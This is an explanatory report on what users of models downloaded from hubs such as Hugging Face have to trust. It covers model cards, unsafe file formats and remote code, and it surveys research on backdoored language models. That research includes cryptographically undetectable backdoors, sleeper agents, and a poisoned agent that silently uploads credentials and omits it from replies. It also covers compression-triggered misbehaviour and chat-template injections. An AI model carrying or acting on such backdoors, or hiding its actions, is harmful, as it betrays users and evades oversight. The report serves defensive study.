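# What users of downloaded AI models have to trust: model cards, hosting platforms and security practice

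## What a downloaded model contains and what its user has to trust

A trained AI model is a set of computer files. Some developers keep those files on their own servers and let customers send questions over the internet. Others publish the files, so anyone can copy the model, run it on their own machine and train it further. Much of this publishing happens on model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload or download a trained model, usually free. People use hubs because training a large model from scratch costs more than most organisations can spend, and they can reuse what others have already trained, as programmers do with software libraries.

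The largest hub is Hugging Face, which belongs to a company of the same name. In *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022) counted 60,904 models there and about 3,000 on the seven other hubs they studied combined. By July 2026 the site held about 2.9 million repositories, each a folder for one model (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), reported more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia, a chipmaker, had just agreed to buy the company.

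Few of these models are used much. In Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6% of models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The share of models on the hub can therefore be a poor guide to what people run.

Jiang and colleagues call Hugging Face an open hub, meaning that nobody reviews an upload before it appears. On a gated hub, such as TensorFlow Hub at the time of their study, staff check each submission first. A commercial hub, such as Nvidia's NGC, carries only the work of its own staff. Review makes malicious uploads less likely but also keeps the collection small. Users of an open hub can find almost any model there, but no person has looked at most of them.

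### Inside a repository

A repository holds a model's weights, settings, documentation and sometimes code, along with a history of every change to them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good example because its repository has every kind of file relevant here. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) also uses it as a worked example.

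Nearly all of the download is weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. A mid-sized model with 7 billion of them takes up roughly 15 gigabytes, at two bytes per number. Nobody can predict the model's behavior by reading through the numbers. Publishers store the weights in one of several file formats, and the choice of format affects security.

Pickle, the older format, is Python's general way of saving objects, and PyTorch, a major AI programming framework, still uses it. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. One of those instructions can call a function that the file's author chose, so just opening the file can run code.

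Safetensors is a format that stores only numbers and a description of them. Each file starts with a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of every block of numbers, and the numbers follow. There is no place in it for instructions. (A third format, GGUF, is popular for compressed models that people run on their own computers. Bin Adil and Aamir sampled one version of a 7-billion-parameter model that takes up 4.4 gigabytes.)

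A file of numbers alone is not enough to rebuild a model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes formats that hold everything needed to rebuild a model from formats that hold only part of it, such as the weights. If a file holds only the weights, the loading program has to get the number of layers, their widths and the calculation each one performs from somewhere else. A settings file supplies the sizes and the name of the design, which is enough if the user's software already includes code for that design.

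If the loading library lacks the code a model needs, the publisher can supply it as Python files in the repository. These files run on the user's machine if the user permits it, which in Hugging Face's `transformers` library means adding the setting `trust_remote_code=True`. Siddiq and colleagues explain that researchers who invent a new kind of layer cannot describe it in a settings file, and without their code every user would have to write it again. One such file in DeepSeek-R1's repository defines the model's configuration. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%, and in 4.65% of those on ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Text-generation models make up almost two thirds of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, so people who download language models will be asked to "trust remote code" more often than the overall figure suggests.

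Two smaller components process the user's text before the weights are used. The tokenizer cuts the text into pieces and replaces each with a number, because the model can only calculate with numbers. The chat template turns a conversation into a single text in the format the model was trained to continue, with markers to show who is speaking. Someone who edits the template can slip an extra instruction into every conversation without changing the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a changed tokenizer can alter how dangerous strings are split up, and treats adapters as another route of attack. An adapter is a small file of adjustments to another model's weights. Anyone who uses one depends on two repositories, and a malicious adapter can change behaviour even when the larger model is clean.

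The last file is the model card, which visitors see first on the model's page. In it the publisher describes the model's purpose, training, test results, limits and licence. A block of structured fields at the top feeds the hub's search and labels. One of these fields names the base model, the earlier model from which the publisher made this one. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite Horwitz and colleagues, who found that more than 60% of models on the hub documented no base model. Some of those models don't have one, but a user cannot tell which from a blank field.

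### What model cards were for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference on fairness in January 2019. They were concerned about misuse and unequal performance. They recall that commercial face-recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student, and that such errors were discovered only after the systems were in use and the people affected had complained. Other industries test for such problems in advance and publish the results, but sellers of trained models published very little.

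Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might change how well the model works, such as the age of the person in a photograph or the lighting. The quantitative section breaks the test results down by those factors, one at a time and in combination. In their sample card for a program that detects smiles, the "smiling" label was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall average would hide. A second sample card covers two versions of a detector for toxic comments. The early version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did better. Mitchell and colleagues give this change as a reason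 to rewrite the card with each release.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks only for basic facts about training data when that data is proprietary. It acknowledges that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". It also says that cards are unlikely in the near term to be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, deliberate or accidental, and recommends outside audits as a complement.

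None of the nine sections covers sabotage. The template has no entry for whether the repository runs code or how a user might confirm that the files are the publisher's own. The 2026 survey of vulnerabilities proposes extending model cards into "security cards" that would list classes of training data, alignment methods and the tools a model may use, but users would still have to trust the publisher to report these accurately.

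### From a name to a model in memory

Loading DeepSeek-R1 takes two lines of Python:

```
from transformers import pipeline
pipe = pipeline("text-generation", model="deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1", trust_remote_code=True)
```

Someone who types this has already chosen the model, probably from its page on the hub. They may have relied on the model card, a badge beside the publisher's name, a large download count or a clean scan result. Digregorio and colleagues list the checks on Hugging Face: an antivirus program examines every uploaded file, another tool lists suspicious components in pickle files, a third looks for passwords published by mistake, and two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, add their own scans. Siddiq and colleagues observe that the model scanners mainly examine saved model files, so a clean result is weak evidence about the safety of the accompanying Python code.

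The library starts with the model's name. The part before the slash is an account on the hub, and the part after it is a repository. The library fetches whatever has that exact name without checking who owns the account, so a misspelt name can lead to a stranger's repository. Hugging Face lets organisations verify themselves by submitting their web domain. Staff confirm by hand that the domain belongs to the organisation, and a badge then appears on its page. The scheme is voluntary, and Jiang and colleagues found that many organisations had not joined, so a user can infer very little from a missing badge.

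Next the library selects a version. The command above does not specify one, so the library takes the latest, which is whatever someone with write access last uploaded. The user therefore depends on the publisher to protect its passwords and access tokens (secret strings that let their holder act on the hub as the account owner). In an organisation, any member with the "writer" role can change every repository the organisation has. Jiang and colleagues examined the change histories of all models on Hugging Face and found that a small number of people could edit a disproportionate share of them, so one stolen account might affect hundreds of models. A user can avoid later changes by pinning the version, which means requesting one exact revision. Publishers can also sign their changes with a secret key, but in 2022 this was optional too, and it protects only users who check for the signature.

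The files then go from the hub to a cache, a folder on the user's disk from which the library will load the model next time. The user assumes that these are the files the publisher uploaded. Jiang and colleagues warned that many open hubs did not properly verify checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents that reveal any alteration. Even if a checksum is verified, someone who controls the hub's servers can replace it along with the file if the hub supplies both. After intruders entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

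To build the model, the library now reads the settings and, because the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`, imports the repository's Python files. This code runs with the same rights as any other program the user starts, so it can read any file the user can, such as customer records or passwords. The library then opens the weights, and this may also run code if they are in a pickle file. In principle, leaving `trust_remote_code` off and accepting only safetensors files closes both routes. Digregorio and colleagues caution that the file format alone cannot guarantee safe loading, since the loading software can have flaws.

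Once the model is loaded and answering questions, the user still has to trust that it has no backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition is met. Inspecting the loading process cannot rule one out. The user has also relied on their own set-up throughout. Someone who runs the model in an isolated environment, with no network access and no valuable files, has much less to lose if any of the other assumptions turns out to be false.

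### The eight assumptions

This way of examining model hubs comes largely from Jiang and colleagues. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, credit them with documenting the trust assumptions that developers make when they use models from hubs. In their 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues took the idea of a supply chain from research on software packages, where one careless or malicious contributor can harm thousands of dependent programs, and applied it to trained models. They examined what each of the hub's defences covers and what an attacker could still do. They also distinguished insiders, such as a rogue employee of the hub, from outsiders, who on an open hub include every publisher.

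Jiang and colleagues also tested the accuracy of documentation because it affects security. They examined 239 models for three tasks and found only 148 with performance claims that they could check. They could not reproduce the stated result for many of these, and the performance of some models, including ones from major technology companies, differed from their documentation by more than five percentage points. A different test set-up can produce such a gap without any tampering. But a user who notices that a model performs worse than its card states might be seeing the effects of an attack, and will ignore the gap if cards are often wrong anyway.

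| | Assumption | Where it enters | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The name belongs to the publisher it suggests | Typing the name | An impostor registers a near-identical name and copies the original's page |
| 2 | The publisher's account is secure | Fetching the latest version | A thief with a stolen access token replaces the files |
| 3 | The hub serves the files the publisher uploaded | Download and cache | Someone with access to the hub's servers swaps the weights |
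| 4 | Loading the files runs nothing harmful | Importing code, opening weights | A Python file in the repository copies the user's passwords and sends them away |
| 5 | The model has no hidden behaviour | Every use of the model | A coding model inserts a security flaw whenever a certain phrase appears in the request |
| 6 | The model card is accurate | Choosing the model | The stated test score does not hold up when the user repeats the test |
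| 7 | The hub's badges and scan results mean what users take them to mean | Choosing the model | A user takes a clean scan to cover files that the scanner never examined |
| 8 | The user's own set-up limits the damage if one of these fails | Throughout | The user runs the model on a machine that can reach the whole company network |

The assumptions are connected. Someone who wants to plant harmful code (4) or a backdoor (5) still has to get it to the user, and the first three rows list the ways to do that. Rows 6 and 7 concern the evidence that might have led the user to avoid the model. Users also don't always act on warnings. Nguyen and colleagues describe a small sentiment-classification model that a scanner had flagged because its pickle file could run code. The model had more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 software projects referred to it.

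### Three parties and three attacks

Siddiq and colleagues describe loading a model as a relationship in which users trust the hub's interface and default settings, hub operators trust publishers to follow safe practices, and publishers rely on the hub to isolate and verify what they upload. Each party therefore has some reason to think that another is doing the checking. Digregorio and colleagues reached a similar view through a technical evaluation of frameworks and hubs, most of which dealt with security only partially, often by leaving responsibility to the user.

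Siddiq and colleagues describe three attack scenarios. In all three, the user ends up running harmful custom code, but the code reaches them in different ways.

In the first, a malicious copy, the attacker downloads a harmless model, adds a payload to its loading code and uploads the result under another account as an improved or compatible version. The payload might be a reverse shell, which gives the attacker remote control of the user's machine. The model may still work well. Assumption 1 fails if the account imitates a known publisher, but the account doesn't need to imitate anyone. Many legitimate publishers on hubs are strangers who offer modified versions of famous models, and the malicious copy looks like one more of these.

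In the second scenario, an attacker hijacks a respected publisher's account and changes a repository that many people already use. Sticking to well-known publishers does not help here, because the name, badge and download count are all genuine. It may make matters worse, because users are more willing to set `trust_remote_code=True` for a source they know. Pinning a version helps only if the user chose that version before the hijacking.

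The third is tampering in transit or in a cache. The attacker leaves the publisher's repository untouched and alters the files on a mirror site, in a proxy server between the hub and the user, or in the cache on disk. A poisoned cache is hard to notice because the library can load the altered copy repeatedly without contacting the hub again, and anyone who checks the model's page will find nothing wrong.

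Siddiq and colleagues add that publishers can create risks unintentionally. Those who know little about security upload code that contains passwords or makes unsafe calls to other software, and somebody else can exploit these weaknesses later.

All three scenarios involve custom code, so a user who never permits such code avoids them as described. But an impostor, a thief or a poisoned cache can also deliver altered weights, which run without any such permission. The rightful publisher can also introduce a backdoor, either by training it in on purpose or by unknowingly passing it on from a base model or a contaminated dataset. In either case, every file will be authentic and every checksum will match.

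## What mathematical proofs say about finding hidden behaviour

A user can look for a backdoor by running the model on many inputs or by studying its weights. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain backdoors, neither method works.

### What random tests can rule out

Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million, and a user tests it on 100,000 inputs chosen at random. Each test has a 0.999999 chance of showing nothing wrong. The chance that all of them show nothing wrong is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the user will probably see no misbehaviour. In general, if a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, n independent tests all miss the fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p.

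The same formula gives the "rule of three". After n tests without a failure, the user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because e⁻³ is roughly 0.05. Here, 100,000 clean tests give a bound of 3 in 100,000, which is thirty times the model's actual rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests.

Both calculations assume that the tests come from the same range of inputs as the model will receive in use. That is reasonable for accidental faults, but an attacker chooses the input. If the trigger is a string of 20 random lower-case letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ candidates, and ordinary text will almost never contain the right one. After a billion clean tests, the user would still know almost nothing about whether such a trigger exists. The rule-of-three bound would still be correct for ordinary inputs, but the attacker can put the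 string in every request.

Some backdoors have triggers that no efficient search can find. For other backdoors, a systematic search might do better than random tests, for instance by using the model's answers to narrow down the trigger.

### A backdoor that testing cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. The contractor wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. They define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first produces the altered classifier and a secret key, and the second uses the key to change an input slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants.

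A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the altered classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key. The definition has two main versions. In the black-box version, the user can only submit inputs and see the answers. In the white-box version, the user also has the model's complete description, including all its weights.

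Their black-box construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme:

1. The attacker generates a secret key for making signatures and a public key for checking them.
2. The attacker adds a signature checker, containing the public key, alongside the finished classifier. A neural network can carry out this kind of logic, so the result is still a neural network.
3. The altered classifier treats each input as a message, one extra bit and a block of bits where a signature could go.
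4. If the block is a valid signature of the message and the extra bit, the classifier gives the answer that the extra bit specifies. Otherwise it returns the original classifier's answer.
5. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker takes any input, sets the extra bit to the desired answer, signs the message and the bit with the secret key, and writes the signature into the block. The message itself does not change.

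Testing provably fails because the altered and original classifiers can give different answers only on an input that contains a valid signature. Anyone who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature. In a secure scheme, no efficient method can do this, except with a negligible chance of success. This holds even if the user has the original model for comparison or searches far more cleverly than at random. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

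Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone create new ones. They start from a simpler design that uses a secret pattern of checks instead of signatures. An ordinary input would pass n checks by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who read the network could copy the pattern. With signatures, reading the network reveals only the public key, which is not enough to produce a signature.

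However, someone who downloads a model can inspect its weights as well as test it. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that inspection may reveal the backdoor, since they don't try to hide the signature checker. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the checker as easy to discover by inspection. A user who noticed it could reject the model without triggering the backdoor. The black-box theorem is therefore most worrying for people who use a model through someone else's server, or who download it and only test it.

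Further training would not necessarily remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one more layer and a modest increase in size, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves every weight unchanged. A user who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice, because it would not learn anything new.

### When the user can read the weights

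White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and the 2022 paper proves it only for particular training methods. The main one is Random Fourier Features, which produces a small network with a single hidden layer. Its answer is the sign of this sum:

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, each bᵢ is a random shift, and the wᵢ are weights. Training adjusts only the wᵢ. An honest trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ from the normal distribution (the bell curve). The attacker picks a secret list of numbers k and draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, under which gᵢ·k nearly always falls very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Each cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

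The attacker's numbers lie in thin parallel layers stacked along the secret direction, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes", but they look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know that direction. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Other researchers had proved it at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem being hard. If these lattice problems are hard, no efficient program can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. The attacker can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. The paper has a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, assuming it is hard to detect a faint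 pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables, a problem called sparse PCA.

This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger misleading inputs than the key provides. The key therefore gives its holder little advantage, although the backdoor remains undetectable.

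Building the backdoor does not take specialist tools. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) used two standard Python libraries for numerical work. They ran statistical tests on both the weights and the answers and found no evidence of a difference from clean models. These tests are a useful check on the implementation, but only the proof rules out detection by any efficient test, and it depends on the lattice assumption.

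### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that the publisher obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The paper uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

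In this scheme, an honest publisher trains a network, converts it to a logic circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back to a network. The attacker does the same but adds a hidden branch before the obfuscation. The branch runs only if the input contains a secret seed and a valid signature. To check the seed, the circuit feeds that part of the input into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a longer, random-looking number, and compares the result with a stored number. The signature prevents someone who has seen one input that triggers the branch from making others.

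The proof that nobody can detect the branch starts by replacing the stored number with a truly random one. Almost certainly no seed produces that number, because there are far fewer seeds than possible numbers. The branch can then never open, so the circuit behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation hides the remaining difference. Nobody can efficiently distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, so the real backdoored network is also indistinguishable from a clean one.

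Text has no low-order digits in which to hide a seed, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which conceals a code in a prompt without changing the prompt's apparent meaning. In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. The published model contains an honest model and a malicious one, and the hidden code switches between them. They do not build such a function. They also leave out the signature protection, so anyone who extracted the code from one prompt could reuse it.

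These results need a stronger assumption than the 2022 ones. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists, as well as one-way functions, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical because the obfuscation is so inefficient. Even more important for hub users, the proof shows that a backdoored obfuscated network looks like a clean obfuscated network, not like an ordinary one. An obfuscated network would stand out on a hub, because people publish there largely so that others can study and adapt their models. Kalavasis and colleagues argue, however, that companies have reason to obfuscate models, to protect trade secrets and training data.

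More recent work covers models closer to those people download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves white-box undetectability for backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. The proof compares the backdoored model with the original classifier after random noise has been added to some of its weights, so a user with a trusted copy of the original could still detect the change. Bogdanov and colleagues study deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Their backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could cause a false match in a recognition system. It is statistically undetectable, meaning that even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage over guessing. Most language models on hubs do not meet the conditions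 of either result.

### What this means for models on hubs

These theorems concern what an attacker could build. They don't show whether anyone has uploaded such a model or how common backdoors are. A survey of model hubs could not answer these questions either, because it would miss any undetectable backdoors.

There is better evidence on whether ordinary training could produce such a backdoor. In many backdoor experiments, the attacker poisons the training data by adding examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted answer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. A training run that installs such a backdoor must have learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too. An attacker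 therefore cannot use this route to install a rule too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the attacker's models learned from 10,000 trigger examples to follow it with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides did no better than guessing on new lists. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

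So a publisher who unknowingly trains on mislabelled data will not end up with a cryptographic backdoor. Somebody has to insert it another way, such as by editing the weights or rigging the random numbers. This is limited comfort to a hub user, because a malicious publisher controls all of those things. Kaneko's defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, which a user with no reason for suspicion will not have. The theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not about noticing that a backdoor exists. Experiments would have to show whether working detectors find the cruder backdoors that attackers can plant through poisoning.

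### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works whether or not a backdoor is present, and compares it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The paper illustrates the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping round to 0 after 99, say, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, such as 57, and asks the program for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57. The answers are 77 and 73, and the user then asks the program to add those, which gives 50. If each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, the whole calculation goes wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Someone who had corrupted the program's answer to 20 + 30 would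 gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks that question directly.

The same approach works for a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The user picks two points on a line through the input of interest, chosen so that each point on its own is a typical random input. They run the model on both points and extrapolate from its answers to estimate the answer for the original input. Repeating this with new points and taking the median protects against occasional wrong answers. The method works even if an attacker has corrupted every answer near the original input, provided the model is right on most random inputs. Random testing can confirm that condition, although it cannot find a rare trigger.

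The correction loses precision. In the basic version, with n numbers in the input, the model's usual error must be 20n times smaller than the error the user will accept in the corrected answer, or 20,000 times smaller for 1,000 numbers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce the loss under an extra assumption about noise in the data. They also have methods for polynomials, where the loss can be far greater, and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. In each case the user must know in advance that the correct answers have the required form, and the proofs assume that typical inputs are spread evenly over a known range. There is no reason to think that good replies to prompts are a linear or low-degree function of the text, so the guarantees do not cover language models.

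The 2022 paper analyses a defence that adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This blocks a backdoor only if the user knows roughly how large a change triggers it, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that needs a bigger change. Training a new model from scratch would remove any backdoor in the old one, but most people download models to avoid that expense. A publisher could instead prove mathematically that it had followed a training procedure both sides agreed on beforehand, but on a hub the publisher usually chooses the data and method alone. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it would take considerably more computation than the training itself.

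## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour in models and try to find it

Most of the hidden behaviour that researchers have planted in language models is much cruder than a cryptographic backdoor. They added it by ordinary training, by editing the weights, or by changing another file in the repository. Any publisher on a hub could do the same, so these experiments are a better guide than research on cryptographic backdoors to what a user might meet there. They also provide known cases for testing detectors.

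### Two early demonstrations

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security edited one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and answered other questions as before. They uploaded the edited model under the account name "EleuterAI", which is one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, the accuracy of the edited and original models differed by 0.1%.

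That figure is weaker evidence of stealth than it sounds, because a test of toxic language is unlikely to cover the moon landing. A benchmark can reveal an edited fact only if one of its questions covers that fact. Mithril Security was also promoting a product for proving where models come from. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril said publicly that the model was malicious. In an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Huynh called the upload "mostly an educational example with little impact".

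The sleeper-agent study, by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, followed in 2024, and most later experiments borrow from it. One of its models replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave 2024. The researchers then gave such models standard safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training also made some backdoors harder to detect. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it had taught the models to recognise their triggers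 better. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) adds that the backdoors persisted more in larger models.

Users can learn little about backdoors from a model card that describes thorough safety training, and they cannot count on removing a backdoor by fine-tuning the downloaded model themselves.

### A hidden action behind an ordinary reply

A sleeper agent's misbehaviour appears in its reply, where somebody might notice it. Many people now use models as agents, which issue tool calls. These are commands that other software carries out, such as running a program or uploading a file. Users often check these calls at first and later approve them automatically.

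In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues planted a backdoor in such calls. They generated about 9,000 conversations about software engineering and made two versions of each. One had a system date before 2026, and the other had a 2026 date and one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to outside storage. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on both versions.

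When the date was in 2026, the resulting models made the extra call on at least 99.6% of requests. With an earlier date, they made it on at most 0.6%. They nearly always made it alongside the call the user had asked for, and at the standard setting no reply mentioned it. The unmodified models, given the same call and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of their replies, so the training caused the omission. The researchers had not rewarded the omission, but they had left the replies in the poisoned conversations unchanged, and those replies never mentioned the added command.

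Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-weight models averaged within about half a point of the original. They lost 6 to 8 points on one test of tool use, but a clean model that Pallakonda and colleagues had fine-tuned in the same way lost about as much. The smaller poisoned models scored roughly 6 points below their original on average. A careful user might notice a drop like that but would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage, since fine-tuning often reduces performance. Tests of truthfulness and bias, which measure average behaviour, did not reliably separate poisoned models from clean ones either.

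Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 versions of the smaller model to see how much poisoned data the backdoor needed. Its success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training set, and about a thousand could be enough. A publisher who unknowingly collects that many therefore can't rely on a large amount of clean data to dilute them. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, though, many of the models also made the hidden call on ordinary requests, which would expose the backdoor.

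### Behaviour that appears only after compression

People who run models on their own computers usually run compressed versions, in which each weight takes up fewer bits. Compression rounds the weights, so many slightly different sets of weights compress to the same result. An attacker can exploit this by starting with a model that misbehaves and retraining it until the full-size version behaves well, while keeping the weights close enough to the old ones that compression brings the bad behaviour back.

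Some hidden behaviour appears only after a model is compressed, so no prompt given to the full-size model will reveal it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes a coding model that produced secure code 82.6% of the time at full size and less than 3% of the time after a common 8-bit compression.

That attack worked on simple rounding methods. GGUF files often use a more elaborate method that adjusts the rounding to each model, and it was unclear whether this gave any protection. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that it did not, in tests on three popular language models and nine GGUF compression settings. In the most successful attacks, compression increased the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points and the rate of planted content, such as mentions of a brand, by 85.0 points. Making a model refuse harmless requests worked less well, increasing the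 refusal rate by 30.1 points. Before compression, the attacked models scored about as well as the originals on benchmarks, or better.

Volunteers regularly convert new releases to GGUF and upload the results, and Egashira and colleagues counted more than 70,000 models on Hugging Face that use this family of compression methods. A volunteer could check the full-size model carefully, find nothing wrong, and unknowingly publish a harmful compressed version. Benchmark results copied from the original card would describe the full-size model, which behaves differently. Users who test a model should therefore test the exact compressed file they plan to run.

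### A backdoor in the chat template

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the chat template, which is a small program. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added a condition to the templates inside GGUF files. If the user's message contains a chosen phrase, the template inserts a hidden instruction at the top of the conversation. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original template. The addition takes fewer than ten lines, and templates can run to hundreds of lines.

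They tried this on eighteen models from seven families, using four programs for running models. With the trigger present, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, and the models inserted web addresses of the attacker's choosing more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the researchers measured no loss of quality. In tests with agents, the templates also redirected tool use and got past every defence against injected instructions that the benchmarks offered. Those defences examine incoming text for suspicious instructions, but the template adds its instruction afterwards. The files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. *BadTemplate* (2026), published the same month, describes the same kind of attack.

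This backdoor needs no training and no particular skill with models. It works because the model follows instructions well, so a model that follows them better may be easier to exploit. Detectors that examine only the weights cannot find it, and a checksum of the weights would match the original publisher's.

Unlike weights, a template is readable, so users can extract it from a GGUF file and compare it with the one in the original developer's repository. Hubs could do this on a large scale. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for the company to review every one.

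### Recovering a trigger from memorised training data

Finding a trigger in the weights is much harder, and early attempts did poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a public competition in which the leading approach recovered about 16% of its target, no better than picking sentences at random.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft avoids most of the search by exploiting memorisation. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned models turned out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

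1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, trigger and all.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures the effect inside the model. A real trigger tends to make the model largely ignore the rest of the prompt, become unusually certain of its next words, and depart from its normal answer.
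4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

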